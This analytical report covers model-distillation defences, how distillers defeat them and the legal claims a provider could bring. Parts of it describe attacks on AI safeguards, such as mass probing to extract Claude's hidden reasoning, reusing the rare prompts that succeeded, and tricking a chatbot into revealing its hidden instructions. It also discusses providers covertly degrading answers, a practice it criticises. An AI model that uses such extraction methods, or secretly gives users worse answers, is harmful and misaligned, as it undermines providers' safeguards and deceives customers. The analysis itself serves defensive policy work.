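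Outsiders also need some assurance that the provider chose its key before the test. A provider that tried 1,000 keys on a model that was not trained on its outputs would expect one to pass at the one-in-a-thousand significance level. To avoid suspicion, the provider could deposit its key with an independent auditor in advance and let the auditor run the test. The auditor would have to keep the key secret, since a distiller who learned it could look for the mark and remove it.

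### Altering answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers so that they gain less from distillation. A distiller who doesn't notice will waste time and computing power on bad training data, whereas one who is banned will just switch to another account. "Subtly" could mean anything from adding a watermark that customers can't notice to giving wrong answers.

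Distillers are so rare that even a good detector can flag ten honest accounts for each distiller, so some honest customers will get altered answers. If the provider used antidistillation sampling at the strength in the table, a wrongly suspected customer who asked 100 school-level mathematics problems would get about 28 wrong answers instead of 9. They would pay full price for these answers and might act on them. For a customer checking a drug dose or a load calculation, getting wrong answers is much worse than losing the account.

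Secrecy also prevents the provider from discovering its own mistakes. Customers who lose their accounts complain, which shows the provider how often its detector is wrong, but customers who get slightly worse answers have no decision to appeal against. If the method works, it also harms people who had no part in the distillation, because they will get the student's errors when they use it.

A provider could leave the final answer alone and alter only the explanation, as Answer-then-Edit does. This removes the worst danger, but customers who use the explanation to check the answer would unknowingly lose that check. Alternatively, the provider could alter answers only when several independent signals point to the same group of accounts. That would spare nearly all honest customers, but evidence that strong would usually justify a ban. Covert alteration would then be worth its risks only where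 a ban would clearly fail, for instance against a network that replaces its accounts within hours.

A provider could also state in its terms that it may alter answers to suspected distillers, without saying when. This is more honest than saying nothing, and customers with critical uses could ask for a guarantee that their account is exempt. Distillers would learn little from the statement, since the agencies say the most advanced of them already check for altered outputs. But customers could not tell from a general warning whether a particular answer was worse than usual.

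When the evidence against an account is uncertain, watermarking its answers with a separate key is much easier to justify than making them worse. An honest customer loses nothing, and although a distiller gets good training data for the time being, the provider has a chance of proving the distillation later.

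## How quickly are defences being overtaken?

Researchers have mostly tested output-level defences against a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the answers. A real distiller has a budget and a release date, and changes methods when one stops working. In harder laboratory tests, researchers defeated one prominent defence with little effort. Evidence from real campaigns is more mixed. Distillers quickly replace banned accounts, but better safeguards have reportedly delayed two Chinese labs.

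### Four defences against a careless distiller

In March 2026 Jiang compared four defences across nine settings. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was an older Qwen model with 7 billion. The first defence had another model reword the teacher's answers, with three levels of freedom. The second replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The third cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the fourth removed the working and left only the result.

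The table shows each defence at its strongest setting. The last column gives the teacher's own score with the defence on, which is the performance a paying customer would get.

| Defence | Student: competition maths (%) | Student: Python (%) | Student: open-ended questions (out of 10) | Teacher: competition maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Rewording with most freedom | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | about 72 |
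| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | about 60 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | about 68 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Only removing the working made much difference, and only in mathematics. Most of the other differences could be due to chance. The rise from 91.5% to 93.9% in Python, for example, is four problems out of 164. The student's score on open-ended questions fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, but the model that marked those questions was the one the student had started from.

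Some of the defences hurt customers more than the distiller. With 30% wrong answers, the teacher lost about 18 points in mathematics and the student lost one point. Rewording broke some of the teacher's programs, so the teacher's Python score fell from 98.8% to about 87%, while the student's score hardly changed.

Six months later, according to Help Net Security, the US agencies suggested varying the answers that suspected distillers receive, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct results by different routes and making the style inconsistent. Changing the route or the style resembles rewording, which gave no protection even at full strength. Limiting the reasoning is closer to removing the working, the only measure that had a large effect.

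However, the experiment is weaker evidence against the defences than it looks. Jiang compares each result with the student trained on unaltered answers, not with the student before distillation. Alibaba reported that, before distillation, the student model scored 75.5% on the longer test from which the 500 mathematics problems come. If it would have scored about the same on the 500 problems, ordinary distillation made it worse, and there was no gain for a defence to prevent.

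The figures for removing the working are also odd. Deleting the steps from a finished solution should not change its final answer, yet the teacher's score collapsed. The procedure probably damaged many of the answers too, and the student then trained on them. Hiding a model's reasoning while leaving its answers intact should therefore harm customers much less than the table indicates.

Jiang argues that a defence that fails against a careless distiller will also fail against a careful one. This is sound, but a defence that stops a careless distiller may still fail against a careful one, so testing against careless distillers can only rule defences out. Jiang also suspects that any rewording that keeps an answer correct and informative keeps its value for training. The results for trace rewriting and Answer-then-Edit are consistent with this, because both methods lower student models' scores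 sharply but also make the explanation less informative to readers.

### What counts as breaking a defence

A defence that survives one kind of distiller may fail against another who has more money or a different type of access. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, therefore want every claim about a defence to specify the distiller it assumes. They do this with three quantities, $(Q, D, P)$:

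- $Q$, the query budget, is the total number of requests the distiller can send to the teacher.
- $D$, the data budget, is the number of different questions the distiller has.
- $P$, the interface profile, describes what the API lets a customer send, how the provider processes the answer, and what comes back.

Anything the distiller does on its own computers counts as free, because the provider can neither see it nor limit it.

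Earlier tests, including Jiang's, set $Q = D$ by asking each question once. In practice, the two numbers need not be equal. Good questions are expensive to prepare, while another request costs a few cents, so a distiller will often have far more requests than questions.

Setting $Q = D$ is especially generous to a defence that makes some answers wrong. Suppose the teacher solves 70% of the problems with the defence switched on. An honest customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again, and will need on average at least

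$$\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.43$$

attempts per problem. For 5,231 problems that comes to about 7,500 requests. A test that allows the distiller only 5,231 assumes that it is less persistent than an ordinary customer. Libon and colleagues propose giving the distiller at least the customer's number, which they call the matched-utility budget. The more a defence spoils the answers, the larger this budget becomes.

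They applied the framework to antidistillation sampling, the defence that steers a teacher towards words that make a student worse. They kept the original study's models and 5,231 school-level problems, and looked at five settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70%. At the three mildest settings, with twice as many requests as questions, the student did almost as well as one trained on unprotected answers. At the stronger settings, the matched-utility budget was enough for the student to recover almost completely.

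Even with $Q = D$, a slightly more careful distiller improved the student, whereas the original study had reported that strong settings of the defence made the student worse than it was before distillation. When the distiller had a larger query budget, changing one optional API feature almost eliminated the defence's effect at every setting tested. Some providers offer this feature, but Anthropic has withdrawn it from its recent models.

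This is a convincing result against antidistillation sampling, but it covers only one defence, small models and school mathematics. The argument about honest customers asking again does not apply to Answer-then-Edit, which leaves the final answer unchanged, though that method may have other weaknesses. Libon and colleagues cite a finding by Allouah and colleagues that antidistillation defences were significantly less effective against a student model that adapts to them.

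Savani and colleagues first published antidistillation sampling in April 2025, fourteen months before this result. The defence was presumably just as weak on the day it appeared, because the Zurich researchers made small changes to the test and did not look for the strongest attack. The fourteen months therefore do not measure how long the defence worked. Protections for image classifiers, artists' work and chatbots also passed tests against fixed opponents, then failed once researchers let the opponent adapt.

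Some defences also depend on secrecy, which can be lost without any attack. In March 2026, a leak of Claude Code's source code exposed two of Anthropic's measures, according to Libon and colleagues. One silently added descriptions of invented tools to the instructions sent with a user's request. The other summarised the reasoning Claude wrote between uses of its tools. Invented tools are much less useful as a defence once a distiller knows to look for them, but summaries still omit the same detail.

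### How fast distillers move

The best-known figure for speed comes from MiniMax's distillation campaign, which redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic was able to observe this because it had detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Anthropic doesn't say that MiniMax had to get past a new defence, so the 24 hours measure how fast it could switch to a new teacher model and don't show how long it would have needed to defeat a safeguard. The figure still sets a deadline for providers, because a defence added a few weeks after a model's release can't protect what distillers have already collected.

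Bans may cause even less delay. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that distillers' systems switch automatically to another pathway when a provider blocks one. Help Net Security adds that central software distributes requests according to which services are available and have quota left. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba "quickly" moved its traffic to a second pool, according to Anthropic's September report. The report does not give the length of the interruption or the amount of traffic Alibaba lost, so readers cannot judge from it whether the ban was worth making.

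A case outside distillation gives a rough idea of how quickly a banned operator can recover. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using subscriptions under new identities. The operator also used grey-market resellers, so a distiller could probably recover at least as fast.

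Distillers study the defences as well. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to see which would reveal its hidden reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. This is a serious problem for providers that judge a defence by its average success rate, because a distiller who has learned which requests work can stop sending the others. Attacks that succeed 0.2% of the time in a provider's own tests could succeed much more often in a real campaign. Altered answers may not go unnoticed for long either, since the agencies report that advanced distillers check their data for countermeasures.

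Providers can also respond quickly. OpenAI stopped the July campaign against its models within four days of the surge, though it had noticed the first low-level attempts more than three weeks earlier.

### Buying the conversations instead

A lab can also avoid the provider and buy logs of other people's conversations, as SenseTime did. According to Anthropic, the transcripts SenseTime bought came from people who had used Claude through third-party applications or routing services. Proxy services often record exchanges without their users' knowledge or consent.

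Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this is hard to stop because the people who held the conversations were legitimate users, so nothing in their behaviour looks like distillation. They would pass an identity check, and a system that links accounts would find no group to ban. The provider would have to act against the intermediary, which may also serve many honest customers.

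Purchased logs are a poorer source in some ways. The lab cannot choose the questions, so it may get thousands of routine requests for each one that would teach its model something new. It also gets only what the intermediary could see, so if the provider sent a summary of the reasoning, the log contains only that summary. Hiding reasoning therefore still gives some protection after the logs are sold, and a watermark stays in the text, but account limits no longer help once someone has recorded the answer.

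On the other hand, logs of real programming sessions show what customers ask for, which a lab would otherwise have to guess. No public data show how many such logs are on sale, what they cost or how much a model improves when trained on them.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The strongest sign that defences are having an effect comes from people close to the Chinese labs. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). One anonymous source said "increasingly effective safeguards against distillation" were partly responsible. Another person said safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development too.

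The sources' statements about Moonshot are more credible because they are awkward for the company. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation, but anyone who says that safeguards slowed its work is conceding that some of that work relied on distillation. However, each claim about safeguards seems to rest on a single unnamed person, and neither includes an estimate of how many weeks the safeguards added.

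A US rule on overseas computing power took effect on 19 November, which makes the cause of the delay harder to identify. The rule is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 was not ready that month, because operators already providing the computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. Z.AI's source expects the rule to matter from now on, and says it could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model's size may also be a cause. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model Z.AI had been building on, and a first attempt at that scale could easily run late for ordinary engineering reasons.

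Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that anti-distillation measures should take effect sooner than limits on computing power because they disrupt post-training for intermediate releases. He said computing limits mainly threaten the long pre-training runs behind flagship models. This is consistent with how distillers use the data, but less so with Z.AI's releases. Z.AI released the intermediate GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while its flagship, GLM-5.5, is late. Z.AI may have had enough data for GLM-5.4 before the safeguards improved, or the safeguards may have mattered less to GLM-5.5 than the source believes.

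Reuters also reported that the time between Moonshot's major releases, usually six months, could grow to twelve months or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Because the forecast depends on that loss, it is not an estimate of the effect the safeguards have had.

As data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to obtain, Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta, according to the source in The Business Times. Z.AI had similarly given up on Claude Fable and turned to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. According to Anthropic, another US lab's leading model then supplied the solutions and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly graded them.

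In both cases the defence seems to have worked for the model it protected. The distiller lost time and its preferred teacher, but went on distilling. Its loss depends on the substitute, and may sometimes be small, as Lambert's observation that the strongest model is not always the best teacher suggests. A provider with strong safeguards can push distillers towards its competitors, and foreign distillers may still acquire the skills from whichever comparable model is easiest to copy.

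### Higher costs, more time

Account bans and identity checks mainly raise the distiller's costs. Suppose a false account costs $5 and lasts for 670 exchanges, the average in Anthropic's February count. A million exchanges would then need about 1,500 accounts, costing $7,500. If the provider banned each account after 100 exchanges, the distiller would need 10,000 accounts, costing $50,000. In either case the tokens would cost another $50,000, at 2,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens. Faster bans would therefore raise the total from about $57,500 to $100,000, which would not deter a company training a model with trillions of parameters. They would matter more to a reseller who pays for tokens with stolen cards, because accounts may be the reseller's largest expense.

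Hiding reasoning, and blocking attempts to recover it, can slow distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day between May and July. At that rate, a distiller could collect 800,000 examples in half a day if every exchange yielded a usable reasoning trace. A defence that cut the yield by 90% would lengthen this to five days, and a 99% cut would lengthen it to 50 days. At Xiaomi's 20,000 exchanges a day, collection would take 40 days without a defence, 400 days with a 90% cut and almost eleven years with a 99% cut.

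The same safeguard could therefore delay the largest distillers by weeks and leave smaller ones with little choice but to buy data or find another teacher model. A 50-day delay is still useful when Chinese labs release major models every six months, but only if the distiller doesn't find a way around the defence in the meantime.

Of the defences that researchers have tested, altering answers has the weakest case. Antidistillation sampling lost most of its effect against a somewhat more persistent distiller, and in Jiang's experiment wrong answers harmed the teacher's customers more than the student. Trace rewriting and Answer-then-Edit did better in their inventors' tests, but independent researchers still need to test them against distillers who adapt.

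No published figure shows how much a defence reduces what a distiller's model (the "student") gains, or how long the reduction lasts. Providers count banned accounts, blocked requests and extracted tokens. Academic researchers measure the student, but they use small models and usually train them once. To fill this gap, researchers would have to compare the cost of a given improvement in a student model without the defence, on the day the provider introduces it, and several months later.

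A provider could obtain this by hiring independent testers with a fixed budget, letting them adapt to its defences, and each time training the same open-weight student on whatever they collected. Anthropic already has much of what it would need. It says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its September report gives neither the number of exchanges nor the students' scores.

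## What claims could a provider bring in court?

As of mid-November 2026, no AI provider appears to have sued a distiller or a reseller that supplied one. Lawyers assessing such a suit have to argue from cases about scraped websites, copied databases and shared passwords.

Suppose a developer outside the United States buys 5,000 accounts from a reseller, which opened them under false names with a provider in California. The developer collects 2 million exchanges, or 400 per account, trains a model on them and publishes the weights. During the collection, the provider bans some accounts and the reseller replaces them. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, the exchanges would normally cost about $100,000.

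*License to Distill*, a legal analysis by Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest labs, distinguishes how the developer gained access to the model from how the developer used the answers for training. US law gives the provider much stronger claims over the access than over the training.

### Breach of contract

To win a claim for breach of contract, the provider must show that the developer agreed to its terms, that the provider met its own obligations, and that the developer broke the terms and caused the provider a loss. The three largest US providers use similar terms for business customers.

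| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing models | No access to build a competing product or service, including by training a model | No use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions | No use of the service to develop competing models |
| Resale | Only with approval | No buying, selling or transferring API keys | No sublicensing of the API |
| Reverse engineering | Banned | Banned | Banned |
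| Outputs | Customer owns them | Customer owns them | Google claims no ownership |

Anthropic's wording, which ConductAtlas reproduces, is the broadest because it covers any "competing product or service". OpenAI bans competing models in its *Services Agreement* but makes exceptions. A version of its *Business Terms* lets customers fine-tune models that OpenAI provides and train classifiers that they do not share. A rival general-purpose model fits none of these exceptions. The false names and the resale are also breaches.

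It is less clear whether the developer agreed to the terms, because the reseller opened the accounts. The provider would argue that the developer accepted the terms by using accounts it knew were subject to them, or that the reseller acted as the developer's agent. Both arguments are weaker if the reseller kept control of the accounts and only relayed the developer's requests.

These claims fail altogether against a second company that buys a copy of the logs and never uses an account. The provider could still sue whoever persuaded the reseller to break its contract, a claim called tortious interference. The first developer is vulnerable to this claim because it ordered 2 million exchanges from a business that depends on breaking the provider's terms. The second company has a better defence because the reseller had already broken the contract before selling it the logs.

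Proving loss is also difficult. If the reseller paid for the tokens, the provider received its usual price. If the reseller used stolen cards, the provider may have lost $100,000, much less than an international lawsuit would cost. The larger loss would be customers who switched to the developer's model. Lawyers quoted in *Is China Stealing American AI?*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, think a provider could claim for those lost sales. But the provider would have to separate the effect of 2 million exchanges from that of the developer's own engineering, and nobody has measured that reliably for a commercial model.

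A provider could avoid some of this difficulty by fixing the damages in advance. The social network X's terms, for example, set a charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects beyond a daily limit. California courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses if the sum was reasonable when the parties agreed to it. A provider that charged a distiller billions under such a clause would have trouble meeting that test.

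The developer could also challenge the terms themselves. An agreement not to compete can violate antitrust law, but the developer would have to prove harm to competition in the whole market, which is difficult while several providers and many open-weight models compete. The developer could object to the ban on reverse engineering too. Variant notes that most US courts have enforced such bans, though one federal appeals court refused to in 1988.

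A current case tests a similar contract claim. The legal publisher Fastcase accuses Alexi, a company that licensed Fastcase's database, of using the data to train a competing research product. Alexi negotiated directly with Fastcase, so it can hardly claim that it never agreed to the licence. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that Alexi denied any breach.

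### Copyright in the answers

A copyright claim would not depend on who had agreed to the provider's terms, because copyright binds everyone. It would also let the provider demand that websites take down the published weights. The provider must own a valid copyright and show that the developer copied protected expression.

A provider's copyright claim over its model's answers would probably fail because the provider couldn't show that it owns the copyright. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the model generated the answers. If a customer contributes enough creative work to an answer, the customer, rather than the provider, may own a copyright in the result as its author.

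The terms weaken the claim further because providers assign customers their rights in the answers. Anthropic makes this assignment "[s]ubject to Customer's compliance" with its terms, and its *K12 Terms* include the same condition. Anthropic could therefore argue that a distiller who broke the terms never received the rights. That argument is sound if Anthropic had rights in the answers to begin with, but the clause covers its rights "if any", and it may have none.

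Variant considers two less direct theories. The provider could claim copyright in the weights and treat the answers as adaptations of them, but the weights result from an automated process. It could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, but the answers do not reproduce that selection, and other people own most of the data.

Even with a valid copyright, the provider would face the defence of fair use, which permits some copying for a new purpose. The provider could cite *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, in which a court rejected the defence for a start-up that had trained a rival legal research tool on human-written summaries. The ruling is on appeal, and the judge limited it to AI that does not generate text. Opposing the defence would be particularly awkward for Anthropic, which relied on fair use itself when authors sued it for training on their books.

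### When a contract claim becomes a copyright claim

Copyright law can also weaken the contract claim. Federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name, and these can include contract claims. The developer could argue that a ban on training is really a ban on copying. It could make this argument even if nobody owns a copyright in the answers, because pre-emption depends on whether the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers.

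Most courts let contract claims proceed because the plaintiff has to prove a promise, which a copyright claim doesn't require. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California accepted that rule but still ruled against X. Bright Data had scraped and sold posts from X's site. The judge held that X could not use standard terms to build a "private copyright system" over posts that its users owned. The parties settled in June 2025, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

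AI providers similarly use standard terms to control what customers do with the answers they receive. The comparison is imperfect because Bright Data collected public posts, whereas the developer in the example used a paid service that produces an answer only when a customer asks for one. The judge also said that contracts negotiated between experienced businesses raise less concern. A provider could therefore strengthen its position by negotiating individually with large customers, though this wouldn't help against accounts that a reseller opened under the standard terms.

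Copyright law is much less likely to pre-empt the terms on false names, resale and evading bans, because it has no equivalent rules. But a provider suing under those terms must prove a loss from the access itself. X lost on this point too, because the only specific loss it claimed came from the copying and sale of posts, and the judge found its claims about strain on its servers too vague.

Anthropic has already argued for pre-emption as a defendant. Reddit sued it in a California state court for scraping posts to train Claude, and Anthropic moved the case to a federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic argued Reddit's claims were not "qualitatively different from rights protected by copyright". In March 2026 the federal judge disagreed and sent the case back. According to Variant, Anthropic has since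 raised pre-emption again in the state court.

If Anthropic sued a distiller, the distiller would quote these arguments back at it. But nothing would formally prevent Anthropic from changing its position, and the ruling against it would help its case. The judge let Reddit's claims stand because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed safeguards and broken access restrictions, as well as copying. The false accounts in the example would support the same argument.

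### Trade secrets

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies have turned to trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual-property law gives them little protection. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the provider must identify information that is valuable because it is secret, and show that it took reasonable steps to protect that information and that the developer obtained it by improper means.

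The last element is the easiest to prove, because improper means include misrepresentation and the reseller lied about who was opening the accounts. The Act permits reverse engineering, but Variant argues that this protects only people who acquired the product fairly. A customer who studied answers it had bought under its own name would have a much better defence.

A provider suing for trade-secret theft would struggle to identify the secret. Its weights are secret, but the developer accused of distillation never had them. Its ordinary answers are hard to call secret because it sells them to anyone with an account. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo that favours government action, suggests that a model's extracted capabilities might together qualify as a trade secret, but calls this a "novel interpretation". CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale'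 theft* described the conduct the agencies alleged in September as trade-secret theft, but no US court is known to have applied that label to distillation.

*Compulife v. Newman* is the provider's best precedent. Compulife ran a database of life-insurance prices from which anyone could get a quote online. A competitor's contractor used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment for Compulife.

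Mass distillation clearly resembles what the contractor's bot did, but the bot reconstructed part of a database that Compulife had already built. A model writes each answer on request, so a distiller has no stored collection of answers to reconstruct. The provider would have to persuade a court that 2 million answers reveal a secret inside the model, and Sokhansanj considers this argument very unlikely to succeed under current law.

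A provider would have a stronger claim if distillers obtained its model's hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete reasoning traces, but that there was "no evidence" that they could. That assessment now looks out of date. Anthropic estimates that its autumn measures cut extraction of reasoning tokens by a factor of 10 to 100, which implies that distillers had been getting a substantial number.

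Suppose 50,000 of the developer's 2 million exchanges contain hidden reasoning. The provider encrypted or summarised that reasoning for every customer, which is good evidence of reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and no honest customer would have received it. The provider would still have to show that the reasoning is valuable because it is secret. The developer would reply that the reasoning works through the developer's own problems, is sometimes wrong, and is similar to what open-weight models produce.

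A company that bought these traces from the reseller could also be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, how the reseller obtained them. Contract law does not give the provider a claim against such a buyer.

The most relevant AI case is *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in 2025. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, accused a Canadian competitor of logging in with a medical professional's identifier and tricking the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. Sokhansanj mentions a trade-secret suit over such tricks, probably this one, that settled before any ruling on the merits. Variant describes a similar suit, *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, as still testing the trade-secret theory. Hidden instructions are easier to treat as a secret than a model's abilities, because they are a specific text that the company wrote.

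A successful provider could recover its loss or the developer's gain. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court could add up to twice that amount. The provider could also claim for sales abroad if part of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed Motorola to recover on this basis for foreign sales by Hytera, a Chinese competitor.

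### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, lets victims sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The Act does not address model training. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says the CFAA may fit criminal cases more directly than trade-secret law does, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials.

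Breaking the terms of service does not normally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his purpose. On that reasoning, an honest customer who later trains a competing model has not violated it either.

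In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping public web pages probably doesn't violate the Act because anyone can visit them. A provider's API is different because it requires an account. hiQ's contractors had also opened fake LinkedIn accounts to view pages behind a login. When the companies settled later that year, hiQ accepted that this conduct could make it liable under the Act. It agreed to a $500,000 judgment and to destroy the data and software it had built from LinkedIn profiles. Because the parties agreed to this outcome, it does not bind other courts.

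The provider's best evidence is what happened after the bans. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that a company that kept accessing Facebook after being told to stop did so without authorisation. In the example, the developer knew the provider had closed some of its accounts and continued with replacements. The developer might answer that the provider had banned invented people and never revoked the developer's own permission. A provider that has identified a distiller should therefore send it a formal letter withdrawing permission, so that the distiller cannot make this argument about any later access.

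If some of the 5,000 accounts used stolen keys, the claim over those accounts is even stronger. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website. The reseller may be separately liable, because the Act bans trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud.

A civil claim requires at least $5,000 in loss. The provider would reach that figure if it spent one dollar investigating each account, but courts disagree about which costs count. In 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had violated the Act by inducing another company to access Ryanair's website without authorisation. The judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in loss. A provider should therefore record what it spent investigating these accounts, since its general security budget may not count.

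Damages under the Act compensate the provider for the intrusion, not for the resulting model. The provider might recover its investigation costs, and perhaps the unpaid token charges, and obtain an order barring the distiller from its systems. These remedies are small, although the intrusion is the distiller's most clearly unlawful conduct.

### Circumvention and unfair competition

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A provider could claim statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act without proving a loss. If a court treated each of the 5,000 accounts as one act, the award would be between $1 million and $12.5 million. If it treated each of the 2 million exchanges as one act, the minimum would be $400 million.

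A provider is unlikely to win these sums because the Act protects access only to copyrighted works, and the answers probably aren't copyrighted. The same problem applies to encrypted reasoning, which the model also wrote. A court also might not find that the developer bypassed a technical measure. Variant cites a 2004 case in which a company entered a database with a password issued to someone else. The court held that the company had evaded the owner's permission but not a technical measure. In a 2007 case, by contrast, the court found that software probably violated the Act by defeating Ticketmaster's tests for human visitors and disguising its users' addresses.

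Several state-law claims could fill gaps left by other claims, and a provider might combine them as Reddit did in its suit against Anthropic. Reddit pleaded breach of contract, tortious interference, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels and unfair competition, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026).

- An unjust enrichment claim asks the developer to give up a benefit it gained unfairly. Copying alone is usually too close to copyright to support it, but the false accounts could.
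- Trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's property, normally requires harm to the provider's servers. Paid requests don't harm a service that exists to answer them.
- California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The provider could ask for an order to stop and for money the developer took from it, but not for ordinary damages.

### Europe, Britain and China

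Anthropic's European customers contract with its Irish subsidiary, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. If the reseller opened some accounts in Europe, the provider might therefore have to rely on European law for claims involving those accounts.

In the European Union, copyright again depends on human creative choices. The EU also has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but the Court of Justice has limited it to investment in collecting existing material, not in creating new material, so answers that a model generates on request probably fall outside it. Contract claims are stronger than in the United States. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a company may restrict the use of a database by contract even if neither copyright nor the database right protects it. The argument that succeeded for Bright Data would therefore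 be much weaker in the EU.

National law can add further claims. Germany bans the sale of an imitation of a competitor's product if the seller dishonestly obtained the knowledge needed to make it. Using false accounts to access a model fits the dishonesty condition well, but a court would have to decide whether a separately trained model is an imitation.

British copyright law is unusual in protecting works that a computer generates without a human author. The owner is whoever made the necessary arrangements, which could mean the provider or the customer who sent the request. Providers' terms normally pass any right to the customer, and the government has consulted on abolishing the protection. Britain has no general law against unfair competition, and its Computer Misuse Act creates crimes rather than civil claims. A provider would probably rely on contract, confidentiality and the rule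 against inducing a breach of contract.

Chinese law may fit the conduct best. Since October 2025, China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has banned businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms that business and disrupts competition. The provider wouldn't need to own a copyright or identify a trade secret. A court could focus on the false names and evaded bans, which are the provider's strongest evidence.

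A Beijing court has also protected an AI model under an earlier version of the law. It ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company that had copied the structure and parameters of a Douyin model for turning pictures into cartoons. Such copying is closer to stealing weights than to distillation, but the court treated the investment in a model as something competitors may not simply take.

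An American provider would find it harder to show harm to competition. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developer would argue that Anthropic had no customers there to lose. The provider would also have to persuade a Chinese court to rule against a prominent Chinese AI company during a political dispute.

### Proving the case and collecting the money

A provider can sue a foreign developer in the United States if the developer accepted a clause choosing American courts or directed its conduct at the country. Chinese AI companies already face suits there. Disney sued MiniMax in September 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master List of Lawsuits v. AI* (2024), a running list of copyright cases. Unlike Disney, which owns its films, a provider probably doesn't own its model's answers.

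The provider would then have to prove in court what companies have so far mostly asserted in reports. It could use account logs to show that the requests came from a group of connected accounts, and a watermark in the student model to show that someone trained it on the provider's text. It would also want payment records, messages and training data to connect the developer with the reseller. A US court can order the developer to hand these over, but Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. The court could penalise a developer that refused, but the provider might still never see the evidence.

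The developer could also demand details of how the provider linked the accounts, which providers have so far mostly withheld from the public. A court can restrict who sees such material, but the provider would still have to trust the opposing lawyers and experts with it.

If the provider won, collecting the money might be the hardest step. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, but guidance on this from China's Supreme People's Court excludes judgments on intellectual property and unfair competition. A contract judgment is therefore more likely to be enforced than one for trade secrets.

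Arbitration is another option, because China has joined the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. ConductAtlas' *AI Model Training Data Use* notes that OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration. But an award binds only someone who agreed to arbitrate, so the provider would still have to show that the developer is bound by terms the reseller accepted. A court judgment is much more useful if the developer has property or income in a country willing to enforce it.

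No court could retrieve the published weights from everyone who had downloaded them. A US judge could order the developer to stop distributing them, and the order might also bind a website that knowingly helped the developer. A company that built a product on the weights before the suit would have no contract with the provider and would not have opened false accounts. Variant predicts that claims against such companies would be weak, even when they are American and easy to sue.

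### The provider's own training data

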